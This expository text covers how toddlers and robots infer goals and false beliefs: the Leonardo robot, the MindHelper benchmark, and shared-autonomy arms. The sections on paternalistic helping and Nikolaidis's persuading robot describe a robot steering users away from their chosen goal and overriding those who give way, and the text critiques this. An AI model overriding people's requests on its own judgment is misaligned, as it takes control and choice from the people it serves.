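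Powell and colleagues point out that a child can track whether someone is aware of an event without representing what that person now believes. In the experiments described earlier, one-year-olds warned adults about a hidden object only if the adult had not seen it, so they only needed to track the adult's awareness. I think toddlers probably do track who has seen what and use it when they help. They may also know what a mistaken person believes, but the helping experiments do not establish this.

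A child can often help a mistaken person without knowing what he believes. The man in Buttelmann's experiment had only one toy to look for, so a child who assumed he wanted it could help him correctly wherever he thought it was. A stricter test would include two things he might want, and the same action would mean he wanted one or the other depending on what he believed. Adults and a robot have taken a test of this kind.

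### Cookies, chips and a robot with two sets of facts

Leonardo is a furry-looking, expressive robot with 65 moving joints, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, gave it software that keeps one model of where things are and a separate model of where each person thinks they are. Both models use the same program and differ only in their input. The input for the person's model is

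$$O' = \{\,P(o) \;:\; o \in O,\; V(o) = 1\,\}$$

- $O$ is everything the robot's sensors report at that moment, and $o$ is a single report, such as "cookies in box A".
- $V(o)$ is 1 if the person can see the thing reported and 0 if not. The software works this out from a cone in front of the person's head and from anything blocking the view.
- $P$ converts a position measured from the robot into one measured from the person.

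Whatever the person can't see never enters their model, so the model keeps the last thing they saw. This is how it comes to contain false beliefs. In one of the tests, the steps were as follows:

1. An experimenter hides cookies in box A and chips in box B while the person and the robot watch. Both models agree.
2. The person leaves and the experimenter swaps the packets. The robot's own model now has chips in A and cookies in B. The person's model does not change.
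3. The person comes back and works at the lock on A. The robot compares the arm movement with movements it can make itself and recognises an attempt to unlock.
4. Using the person's model, the software follows the usual order of actions upwards. Unlocking A leads to opening A, which leads to the cookies, so the person wants cookies.
5. The software takes that goal over to the robot's own model, in which the cookies are in B, and plans help from there.

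If the software used the robot's model in step 4, it would infer that the person wanted chips. If it used the person's model in step 5, the robot would send them to the wrong box. In the caterpillar task, toddlers needed to keep the two models separate only if they could not assume the goal in advance. Nobody could assume it in the robot's task, because either packet was a plausible goal.

### Twenty adults and one robot

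Breazeal and colleagues first gave the tests to 20 adults. Each sat opposite an actor who was trying to get a packet requested on a card. The adults had a packet of each kind beside them, could hand over only one, and were not allowed to speak. A combination lock kept the actor busy for 30 to 45 seconds, which gave the adults time to think. There were four tasks, the last in two parts.

| Task | What the actor does | What the actor wants | Adults who gave the right packet | Adults who gave the wrong packet |
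|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing moves | Tries the box that holds the chips | Chips | 16 | 2 |
| 2. Swap behind the actor's back | Tries the box that used to hold the cookies | Cookies | 14 | 3 |
| 3. The same, with padlocks | Tries a third box, which holds the key to the box where the chips were | Chips | 13 | 0 |
| 4a. Two actors, one of whom missed the swap | Tries the box that used to hold the cookies | Cookies | 14 | 0 |
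| 4b. The actor who saw the swap | Tries the same box | Chips | 13 | 4 |

In the padlock task, five of the adults who gave neither packet pointed to the right box, lock or key instead. This was almost as useful as giving a packet, because the chips were now in a box whose key lay in plain view.

Four adults failed to give the right packet even in the first task, where nobody had a false belief. Only two or three more failed in each task with a false belief, a difference that could be chance in a group of 20. Some participants said they had trouble remembering where things were and who knew what. The wrong packets in task 4b also suggest this, since anyone who mixed up the two actors would have handed over cookies.

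Leonardo can't pick up a packet, so Breazeal and colleagues gave it a panel that could open either of two small boxes near the person, each containing a different snack. It opened the right box in every task. Without the panel, it could only point. It pointed to the box with the right snack in tasks 2 and 4a and to the key in task 3, and did nothing in tasks 1 and 4b, where the person was already at the right box.

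Breazeal and colleagues note that it is interesting that the robot succeeded where many adults did not. The comparison is less flattering to the robot than it looks, for several reasons:

- **The robot did not have to see in the ordinary sense.** Ten motion-capture cameras followed reflective markers on the packets, lids and locks and on the people's headbands and gloves, to within millimeters.
- **It knew the possible goals.** Its designers had given it the relevant actions and the order in which they lead to a snack. The software also settles on a single goal and keeps no goal probabilities, which Breazeal and colleagues say they would have to change for more complex settings.
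- **It cannot forget.** Memory was part of what the adults found hard.
- **There is one reported outcome per task.** The adults' scores count how many of 20 people succeeded, but the robot's results give no rate over repeated trials.

The robot's model of the person also contains only what they could have seen. If someone had told the actor about the swap in the corridor, the robot would still have treated them as mistaken.

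The same two models help when a person gives an incomplete instruction. In another of Breazeal and colleagues' experiments, a teacher filled the holes in a set of blocks with pegs, except for a blue block that a barrier hid from her. Copying her would mean leaving blue blocks empty, but she probably meant to fill them all. Of 21 adults who saw only pictures of the result, 12 left the blue block out. Of 20 who sat opposite the teacher, one left it out, but only six clearly filled every hole. The other 13 followed other rules. A simulated Leonardo favored "fill them all" when it used the teacher's view and "all but blue" when it did not.

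### A harder test in simulated homes

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MindHelper*, gave their software much less help than Leonardo had. It watches events unfold in simulated homes and has to work out for itself when somebody is mistaken and whether it matters. In one scene, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while he is busy with something else, because a false belief alone is no reason to step in. Once he looks for the apple and fails to find it, the robot should take it out of the refrigerator and give it to him.

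Zhang and colleagues' system, MindClaw, has a table with one part for where objects are and another for where each person believes those objects are, much like Leonardo's two models. At each step, it either updates the table, works out whether someone needs help, plans an action or does nothing. They compared it with general models that received each observation and decided directly what to do.

| System | Stepped in at the right time when someone needed help | Stayed silent when nobody did | Completed the task |
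|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0.00% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

(The paper's abstract gives MindClaw 36.63% for well-timed help, but the average reported in the results matches 35.71%.)

A high score for silence means little on its own, because a model can get one by never acting. OneThinker, one of the other models, did nothing in any episode, so it scored 100% for silence and 50% on the average of the two measures. MindClaw's average of 67.81% is therefore only 17.81 points above the score for doing nothing. The table also doesn't include the newest models or GPT-6 Astra, which Yang and colleagues used in their tests of timing.

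When Zhang and colleagues removed the belief table, MindClaw completed no tasks, and it did not start planning an action in 76.09% of the cases that called for one. With the table, it still failed about six tasks out of seven. In MindHelper, a robot can fail by not noticing that anybody has a problem or by choosing the wrong sequence of actions, as well as by misjudging someone's beliefs, which had looked like the hard part in Leonardo's tests.

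### Getting something other than what you asked for

A person who is mistaken can ask for the wrong thing, and the helper then has to choose between the request and its purpose. Bridgers and Gweon describe a 2013 experiment by Martin and Olson in which an adult asked for a cup that was cracked, and three-year-olds gave her an intact one. Paternalistic helping means giving people what the helper thinks serves their goal instead of what they asked for. The children understood that the adult wanted the cup for a purpose and that the cracked one would not serve it.

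Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello made a similar comparison between children and chimpanzees in 2020. Both species helped when the requested object would work. When the helpers knew it would not work, only the children gave the other individual what she needed instead of what she wanted. This fits the idea that young children care about the person, but goal contagion would also explain it, because a child who had taken on the goal of pouring water would avoid a cracked cup no matter who was thirsty.

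### A robot that persuades

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that tries to change the user's mind. They point out that a user may choose a grip that will slip, or may stack a heavy item on a fragile one. The robot is given the better goal, and moves towards it if the user seems likely to go along.

The software describes each user by a number $w$, the probability that she switches to the robot's goal when she sees the robot heading for it. With probability $1 - w$ she sticks to her own. The robot doesn't know $w$, so it starts with several possible values and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose it begins with five equally likely values, its own goal is obvious, and the user keeps pushing towards her own bottle:

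| Willingness to switch, $w$ | At the start | After she insists once | After she insists twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The chance that the user will switch next time falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to about 0.17. Whether the robot persists depends on the penalty for disagreeing with her. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for the other, and subtracted 0.32 for each step in which it visibly pursued a different goal from the user's. If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, the extra point would outweigh the penalty for three steps of disagreement but not for four. Without the penalty, the robot would ignore the user, because in shared autonomy only the robot's movements affect the task.

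In one test, 51 people used a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. Some worked with a robot that tried to persuade them, some with one that always followed their preference, and some with one that always went for the better bottle.

Of the 16 people with the persuading robot, 9 guided it to the better bottle in the last of three rounds, and 12 did so at least once. Of the 17 people with the obedient robot, 15 got their own choice every time. People rated their trust in the persuading robot at 3.94 out of 5, which was significantly higher than the rating for the robot that never gave way (p = 0.010) but not reliably different from the rating for the obedient robot.

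Neither bottle was better. The researchers asked each person which one they wanted to take first and then defined the other as better, to imitate a situation in which, for example, the chosen one was too heavy. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can change what people choose and keep their trust, but not that this helped anyone. The same method would work just as well for a robot that was wrong. According to the paper, the researchers warned only the people with the persuading and obedient robots that their robot "has a mind of its own", so the third group may have given their robot lower trust ratings partly because its behavior surprised them.

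Even users who never give way ($w$ = 0) don't always get the bottle they want. In simulations, such a user sometimes began by pushing straight ahead, and by the time the software had inferred that she was stubborn, the arm was so near the other bottle that it kept going.

### When to override a request

The best argument for overriding a request is that it can be poor evidence of what the person wants. Someone who asks for a cracked cup to drink from usually doesn't know about the crack and would prefer a different cup. A helper who hands over the cracked one follows the request but doesn't serve its purpose. A robot with a good view of the table may also have information that a seated user lacks, such as how firmly its gripper will hold a bottle, and there may be no time to explain before the bottle slips.

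One argument against correcting a request is that the helper may be the one who is mistaken. A woman who asks for a cracked cup may want to mend it, and a child or robot that misunderstands her aim will confidently override a good request. People also dislike losing control, as some of Belsare and colleagues' participants did even when the help was faster.

Another objection to the persuading robot is that it learns which users give way and overrides them most, while stubborn users generally get what they ask for. Giving way is not evidence that a user is wrong. A person who depends on a robot arm all day may give way because using a joystick to resist the robot is tiring, and she can't take the other bottle herself.

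Telling the person about the mistake avoids most of these difficulties. A helper who tells someone that the cup has a crack corrects her false belief and lets her decide what to do. Many of the 2½-year-olds tried to tell the man where his caterpillar was, and Leonardo pointed to the right box when it had nothing to give. The case for silently substituting something else is strong only when the person can't take in the information or there is no time to give it.

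Giving someone information does not resolve every case. The man with the biscuits would be glad to hear that they are in the blue tin. He would also be glad to hear that they contained nuts, if he was allergic and didn't know they did. But he already knows about the sugar and what his doctor said, so a helper who brings him an apple instead corrects no mistake and only puts their judgement of his health ahead of his own.

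## When the helper has the wrong goal

The helper who brings the man an apple knows that he wants biscuits and overrules him. Other helpers try to give people what they want but get the goal wrong. Help is misdirected when the helper carries it out well but it serves a goal the person does not have. For example, a robot might smoothly pick up a mug for a woman who was reaching for the spoon beside it. If the robot goes for the spoon and drops it, it has the right goal but lacks the skill.

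Misdirected help has four main causes:

| Cause | Example | Why the helper goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous movement | The mug stands directly in front of the bottle she wants | A push towards the bottle is also a push towards the mug |
| Goal missing from the list | She wants a spoon, and the software has listed only the mug and the bottle | The software can only choose the mug or the bottle |
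| Goal that changes midway | She heads for the mug, sees that it is dirty and turns to the bottle | Her earlier movements still count in favor of the mug |
| No failure at all | She puts the mug down at the far end of the table on purpose | The scene looks the same as if she had lost hold of it |

Someone who throws a marker on the floor on purpose has not failed at anything, so picking it up for them would be misdirected help. The control conditions in the toddler experiments measure how often children leave the marker where it is. Robots are seldom tested this way, and when they are, they can do poorly. The tabletop robot, for example, often moved something when it should have done nothing.

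The more probability the software gives to one goal, the longer it takes to follow a change of mind. In the earlier example with the mug and the bottle, each clear nudge multiplies the odds by three. After ten nudges towards the mug, the woman would need ten towards the bottle to make the two equally likely. Fu and colleagues prevent this build-up by capping each goal's probability at 0.95. At that cap the odds are 19 to 1, so three such nudges towards the bottle would put it ahead.

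### A spoon that is not on the list

In that example, two nudges raised the mug's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose the woman instead wants a spoon a little to the left of the mug, and the software has not listed it. A nudge towards the spoon would be unlikely if she wanted the mug and even less likely if she wanted the bottle, with likelihoods of, say, 0.06 and 0.02, a tenth of the earlier figures.

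After two such nudges, the mug's probability is again 0.9. Scaling the probabilities to add up to one keeps the ratio between the mug and the bottle but discards the fact that neither goal explains her steering well.

The next table shows what would happen with a longer list, again starting from equal probabilities. The spoon's likelihood is 0.6 for each nudge. The last row replaces the spoon with "something else", which has a likelihood of 0.2 whatever she does.

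| Goals on the list | Mug | Bottle | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug and bottle | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Mug, bottle and spoon | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Mug, bottle and "something else" | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The extra entry would prevent the mistake, but it would also delay help when she did want the mug. Even if she steered clearly towards it, two nudges would bring the mug's probability to 0.82 instead of 0.9. The designer also has to choose the 0.2. If it is too high, the robot rarely helps, and if it is too low, the robot goes back to fetching the mug.

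### Does skill make a wrong guess costlier?

A clumsy helper with the wrong goal does not get very far. This suggests an argument that misdirected help gets worse as helpers improve:

1. A helper acts on its best guess about the goal, and skill at moving things does not improve the guess.
2. A more skilled helper gets further before the person can react, and its designers tend to let it take more of the control.
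3. The further it has gone towards the wrong goal, the more the person has to stop, undo and do again.
4. So if two helpers guess wrong equally often, each wrong guess costs more with the more skilled one.

A robot's skill at moving its arm generally does not improve its guess about a person's goal, because separate parts of the software infer the goal and move the arm. Heavy assistance can make the guess worse if people steer as loosely as the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study did when the robot helped aggressively.

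The argument covers only the cost of wrong guesses. A skilled helper also saves more time when it guesses right, so whether skill is worth having depends on how the gain and the loss compare. Suppose a right takeover saves $G$ seconds, a wrong one costs $L$ seconds, and the goal the robot would act on is the right one with probability $p$. On average, acting saves

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

seconds, which is more than nothing only if

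$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If taking over saves 8 seconds when the robot has the right goal and wastes 20 when it has the wrong one, the robot should take over only when its probability of being right is above 20/28, or about 0.71. After one clear nudge, the mug's probability was 0.75, so taking over would save one second on average. At 0.9, it would save 5.2 seconds.

If more skill doubled both the gain and the loss, the threshold would stay at 0.71. But the gain is limited, since a robot cannot save more time than the task takes, while the loss has no such limit. A helper strong and fast enough to knock over a full jug can cause a loss far larger than anything it could gain by helping with a mug, and in that case the threshold rises with skill.

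The threshold for taking over is highest for acts that nobody can undo. If a wrong takeover causes a spill that takes two minutes to clean up, the threshold is 120/128, or 0.94. If it breaks something that takes an hour to replace, the threshold is 3,600/3,608, or 0.998. Software that caps every probability at 0.95 would never reach 0.998, so a robot following this rule would always leave such acts to the person.

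The argument fails when mistakes are easy to undo. If the arm backs off at a touch of the joystick and a wrong move wastes only two seconds, the threshold falls to 2/10, and acting is worthwhile even on a poor guess. Skill can help here too, because a quick robot can return the mug as fast as it took it.

The rule also assumes that $p$ is correct, but $p$ will be too high if the software's list leaves out goals the person might have. Suppose the software gives the mug a probability of 0.9, but there is a one in five chance that the woman wants something not on the list. The true probability is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is barely enough to justify acting. If the chance of an unlisted goal is higher than about one in five, a robot that takes over at 0.9 loses time on average, although it calculates a gain of 5.2 seconds.

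### What wrong guesses cost in experiments

Dragan and Srinivasa roughly estimate that aggressive help is worthwhile if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases, a threshold of 0.84. At that threshold, aggressive help loses about five times as much when the robot's guess is wrong as it gains when the guess is right, so a loss of 20 seconds against a gain of 8 is not an extreme example.

Their software was wrong about which of two listed objects the student wanted. Belsare and colleagues tested what happens when the wanted object is not on the list. Their 18 participants had to grasp an object standing behind two others, in the gap between them. One version of the robot's help used a fixed list of only the two front objects. Another built its list with the camera on the robot's wrist, as described earlier.

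| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Direct control | Help with the target missing from the list | Camera-based help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly did the robot do the task? | 4.61 | 2.06 | 5.17 |
| How helpful was it? | 2.06 | 1.83 | 5.16 |
| How trustworthy was it? | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| How in control did you feel? | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |
| How frustrating was the task? | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |
| Would you work with it again? | 5.72 | 3.33 | 5.67 |

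People did significantly better with no help than with help from the short list. The arm kept switching between the two objects in front while people tried to steer past them, and one participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Nobody preferred the short-list version. Belsare and colleagues think people managed the task only because the robot's share of control was capped at 0.8.

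The researchers designed the task to be easy by hand and hard for a robot with a short list of objects, so the size of the effect is not typical. The experiment also shows that the problem can occur even when probabilities don't have to add up to one. This software scored each object separately, mainly by how near it was to the hand, and a hand on its way to the target was always close to one of the listed objects.

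An out-of-date list did much less damage. In the shelving task, a teammate kept unloading and moving drinks, so the positions on the fixed list became wrong during the task. People were still much faster with the fixed list than with direct control, and about as fast as with the camera-based version. This may be because the robot always had the right positions for the free places on the shelf, which are the goals for half of the work. Participants still rated the camera-based version as more helpful, at 6.11 against 5.0 for the fixed list.

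*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a similar struggle with software that does use goal probabilities. A person wanted to open a drawer, but the robot's list of possible goals contained only two objects, a notepad next to the drawer and one other object, and not the drawer itself. The notepad and the drawer were both in front of the robot, so at first the help moved the arm the right way. The software then became increasingly certain that the notepad was the goal. When the person steered away from it, the robot pushed back, and the arm stopped moving. The researchers chose this single run as an illustration, so it does not show how often such deadlocks happen.

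In a simple model, the person and the robot each push harder the further the arm is from their own goal. Suppose the person wants the drawer handle, the robot is aiming for a notepad 20 centimetres away from it, and the robot's share of control is 0.6. The arm stops 12 centimetres from the handle and 8 from the notepad, because 0.4 × 12 equals 0.6 × 8. In this model, the arm's final distance from the person's goal is the robot's share times the distance between the two goals, so with a share of 0.1 it would stop 2 centimetres from the handle. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like these, the error of their own system cannot stay above the robot's share times the distance between the goals.

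### Searching for scenes that go wrong

Researchers who test a robot on a few scenes they chose themselves may miss its worst mistakes. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) wrote a program that searches for them. They used it to test hindsight optimization, the method that picks the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. Each scene had two bottles on a table and a simulated user who steered towards one of them along a nearly straight line. The program could move the bottles and shift five points on the user's line sideways by up to 5 centimetres.

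1. The program starts with random scenes and sorts them into a grid, by the distance between the bottles and by how far the user strays from the best path.
2. Each cell of the grid keeps only the scene in which the robot took longest to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds.
3. The program picks a stored scene at random, changes it slightly and runs it.
4. The new scene goes into its cell if the cell is empty or the robot took longer than in the scene already there.

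The grid is meant to avoid two kinds of useless result. A search for the single worst scene would find a user who always pushes the wrong way, which is an obvious cause of failure. Random scenes would mostly have similar distances between the bottles, so they would rarely include bottles that are very close together or far apart.

Some failures were predictable, such as the robot going to the wrong bottle when the user steered badly. More surprisingly, when one bottle stood behind the other as seen from the robot, the robot never reached the right one, even when the user steered almost perfectly. A likely reason is that pushing towards the far bottle also means pushing towards the near one. Better steering would not have helped, and neither would a longer list, since both bottles were already on it.

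Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the failures to how the assistance software works rather than to the simulation, and they reproduced some of them on a real arm with a person steering. However, their simulated user followed one line, while a person might lift the arm over the near bottle. Because the program searches for failures, its results do not show how often they would happen in a kitchen.

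### Complaints about interruption and resistance

In Fu and colleagues' 2026 study, 12 participants compared four ways of steering a robot arm through tasks on a table: a joystick alone, CASPER, SAPS, and the researchers' own system, which uses a particle filter to add, drop and reweight its guesses about the person's goal as the task goes on. Participants complained that CASPER interrupted them and that SAPS "often resisted their inputs".

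The two complaints have different causes. CASPER inferred the wrong goal, and tasks took longer because people had to keep overriding it until it inferred the right one. Participants told SAPS their goal aloud, for example to open the cabinet, but its neural network proposed movements that differed from theirs. Eight of the 12 ranked SAPS last. A robot that has been told the goal can therefore annoy people more than one that keeps getting it wrong, if it moves toward the goal differently than they would.

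Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the researchers' own system, and the other preferred the joystick alone. The system gave the robot only a 0.1 share of control, and only once a goal's probability passed 0.8. People succeeded about as often and took about as long as with the joystick alone, but they spent less of the time steering.

### Noticing that no known goal fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, start from the fact that the usual update loses, that none of the goals explains the steering well. They give each goal $g$ its own confidence score, which does not depend on the other goals:

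$$c_g = \frac{n}{2\,(\lambda + W_g)}$$

- $n$ is the number of steering readings so far, times the number of directions in which the arm can move.
- $W_g$ is the cost the person has wasted if $g$ is the goal. It is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of getting to $g$ from here, minus the lowest cost of getting there from the start.
- $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the score from becoming huge when the person has wasted almost nothing.

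The robot's share of control is $1 - 1/c_g$, where $c_g$ is the score of the most likely goal, or zero if $c_g$ is 1 or less. Suppose the software has taken four readings in three directions, so $n$ is 12, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the woman has wasted 0.5 units of cost on the way to the mug, the mug's score is 12 ÷ 2 = 6, and the robot's share is 0.83. If she is heading for the spoon, and her path wastes 11.5 units as a route to the mug, the mug's score is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. The robot then does nothing, even if the mug's probability is 0.9.

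To check this, Zurek and colleagues had a simulated arm follow the best path to a goal that was not on the list. The probability of one of the listed goals soon rose to almost 1, so a robot that relied on probabilities would have taken over completely. But the confidence scores of all the listed goals stayed low enough to leave the user in full control.

Eleven people then steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the new method helped as much as ordinary blending. When the task was new (reaching an unlisted place, or pouring from a cup), people pressed fewer keys than with ordinary blending (p = 0.0005) and kept closer to the path they were asked to follow (p = 0.005). They did about as well as without any help, which is the best possible result when the robot hands back control. In the questionnaire, they rated the robot poorly on new tasks until it had learned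 them.

On this study's pouring task, ordinary blending produced the most economical movements because it took the arm smoothly to the wrong place and kept people from pouring at all. Blending would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only smoothness.

### A harder test of handing back control

Jonnavittula and colleagues later compared Zurek's method with their own system, SARI, on a real robot arm. SARI has no list of goals. One neural network recognises what the user is doing, another copies how the user did it before, and a third checks whether the current movement resembles anything recorded. The third sets the robot's share of control, which should drop when the user does something new.

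Ten people without disabilities did three cooking tasks: dropping a lemon into a pan, pouring soup into it, and stirring. They tried pouring with robots that had seen only the lemon task, and stirring with robots that had seen both the lemon task and pouring. The robot's share of control could not go above 0.6.

With Zurek's method, the share stayed close to 0.6 on both new tasks, and people took significantly longer than with no help. With SARI, the share was much lower and people could work without interference. Nine of the ten people preferred SARI overall.

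This result is awkward because the earlier study found that the method worked. The new tasks may have been harder to recognise as new because pouring soup begins like dropping a lemon, with the user picking something up and carrying it to the middle of the pan. A confidence score based on wasted effort gives little evidence of a new task while the movements for both tasks are the same. In the 2021 study, by contrast, the person was heading for a different place or pouring in the wrong place.

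Three problems weaken the comparison somewhat. SARI's designers also built the version of Zurek's method that they tested. They treated 30 attempts as independent in their statistics, but ten people made three attempts each, so the true uncertainty is larger than they report. They also give the same t value (40.928) for both new tasks, which is probably a copying error. The difference in the robot's share is still too big for these problems to explain.

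Fu and colleagues' simpler check hands back control only if the joystick points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every listed goal. It catches a user who turns back, but if she wants a spoon near the mug, 60 degrees to one side, the robot could keep steering towards the mug. If the robot's share of control is 0.1 and it pushes as hard as she does, it would bend her path by only about five degrees. In this system, the small share therefore protects her more than the check does.

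### Learning the goal it lacked

When the robot hands back control, the person has to do the whole task by hand, and will have to do it again next time unless the robot learns it. In Zurek and colleagues' study, each person demonstrated the two new tasks five times, and the software worked out a cost function for each task and added it to the list. Afterwards, people pressed fewer keys on both tasks than without help. Their movements improved only for pouring, since reaching for a spot is simple enough to do well alone.

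SARI learns from ordinary use instead of special demonstrations. In an earlier study with another ten people, participants reached for a cup and opened a drawer nine times each, and the researchers retrained the software after every three attempts. After six attempts at the drawer, people spent much less of the time steering than they did without help. Training took under ten minutes, compared with more than eight hours for the version of Zurek's method that the researchers ran.

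When Fu and colleagues' system has no ready-made skill for a task, it records what the user does, and a language model writes a program from the recording. On tasks new to the system, people steered throughout the first attempt, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded within the 90-second limit. With SAPS, the success rate on these tasks was about 67%.

Once people trust a robot that learns from use, they may stop steering, so the recordings contain mostly the robot's own movements. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing only the sessions in which the person corrected something. SARI also got worse as a simulated user taught it more kitchen skills, up to eight, because the same arm position can occur in several of them. It did not get worse with up to 20 simple reaching goals. A man who uses a robot arm every day tried SARI remotely, but only on tasks it already knew, so his session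 did not test how it handles new ones.

### Showing the guess

A user can correct the robot's wrong guess earlier if she can see it. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of displaying the robot's estimated probability of each goal. In the online study, 25 people watched the start of an animated arm's movement and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. In the laboratory study, ten people steered a real arm to a green cube. People gave less input in both studies when they could see the probabilities as percentages (t = 4.27 online and 2.99 in the laboratory), and the laboratory participants preferred seeing them.

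The researchers also conclude that people step in more when the robot is wrong. That is plausible, but the figures they report are totals over all the trials, and the totals went down. These figures are much better evidence that people let go when the robot is right than that they resist when it is wrong.

Once the user can see the guess, a push means something different. If the display shows 90% for the mug and she still pushes, she probably disagrees, since otherwise she could save herself the trouble. Hoegerman and colleagues put this into the cost that they assume people try to keep low:

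$$\text{cost}(a, g) = \big[d(x+a,\, g) - d(x,\, g)\big] + P(g)\,\lVert a \rVert$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the robot's hand to goal $g$, $x$ is the hand's position, $a$ is the user's push and $\lVert a \rVert$ is the size of the push. Without the display, effort counts fully for every goal, so the last term has no $P(g)$. The smaller the penalty for a push under a goal, the more the push raises that goal's probability.

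Suppose the display shows a probability of 0.9 for the mug and 0.1 for the bottle, and the user pushes one unit straight ahead, which brings the hand about one unit nearer to both. Under the old rule, the push has the same cost for either goal, so the probabilities don't change. Under the new rule, its cost is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 if she wants the mug and −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 if she wants the bottle. With the paper's scaling constant set to 1, the push is about 2.2 times as likely if she wants the bottle, so the mug's probability drops to 0.80.

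Twelve people used this version for three kitchen tasks. In every task, they gave significantly fewer inputs than with the other systems, one of which also showed the percentages but kept the old rule. They also found this version easier to control. With the display alone, the woman who wants the spoon would see 90% for the mug and know that the robot was wrong, but she could not use the screen or the joystick to tell it what she wanted.

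### Asking first

A question costs time, though usually less than a mistake. Suppose that asking "the mug?" and getting an answer takes two seconds, and that the robot acts only if the answer is yes. With the earlier figures of 8 seconds saved and 20 lost, the average saving is as follows:

| Probability that the guess is right | Act without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14.4 s | −0.4 s |
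| 0.5 | −6.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 0.75 | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.9 | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| 0.95 | 6.6 s | 5.6 s |

The robot should ask between 0.25 and 0.9, keep quiet below that range, and act above it. Asking also gives some protection when the robot's list of possible goals is too short, because a user who wants the spoon can say no.

In the calculation, the tenth question is as small a burden as the first. CASPER's spoken guesses are a form of asking, and people found them intrusive when the guesses were often wrong. Each question is a greater burden for people who can't speak or who have trouble pressing a key.

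### Taking the step that can be undone

A robot can also split an action into parts and apply a different threshold to each. Suppose moving the gripper to a point above the mug saves 4 seconds if she wants the mug and wastes 3 if she does not. The robot should make that move if the probability that she wants the mug is above 3/7, or 0.43. The threshold for picking the mug up is the 0.71 worked out above, and the threshold for pouring coffee into it is 0.94 if a spill would take two minutes to clean up. At a probability of 0.5, the robot could move the gripper above the mug and wait. At 0.75, it could pick the mug up and leave the pouring to her.

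Hindsight optimization gets part of this result without any thresholds, because it favors movements that help no matter which object the user wants. Both Fu and colleagues and Belsare and colleagues leave opening and closing the gripper to the user, so the robot never grasps or releases an object based on a guess. Neither team tested the effect of this rule on its own.

### Wrong guesses by toddlers

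Experimenters have counted toddlers' wrong guesses but have not measured how much those guesses hinder the person being helped. In Hobbs and Spelke's test with two hidden toys, about 44% of the toys that 14-month-olds handed over were the right ones, compared with about 64% for 24-month-olds. A robot that was right 64% of the time would be below the 71% threshold and would lose its user time.

The toddlers' mistakes do much less harm, however. A child who holds out the wrong toy has done nothing that the woman needs to undo, and she can shake her head and point. If the right toy saves her five seconds and a wrong one loses her two, help saves time on average when the child is right more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the time, and even the 14-month-olds were right more often than that. Small children also lift little and move slowly enough for an adult to stop them, so the problem of skill making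 wrong guesses more harmful hardly applies to them.

These figures for seconds saved and lost are invented, because no real ones come from the experiments with children. The adult in them follows a script, thanks the child or stays neutral, and has no task of their own to finish. The studies therefore leave out the problem Wynn raises, that toddlers can get in the way. Researchers could measure it by timing parents on a real chore, such as laying a table, with and without a toddler's help, and noting each time the child fetched something the parent did not want. Repeating this at two, three and four years would show whether wrong help wastes more time as children grow stronger and quicker, or whether their guesses improve fast enough to make up for it.
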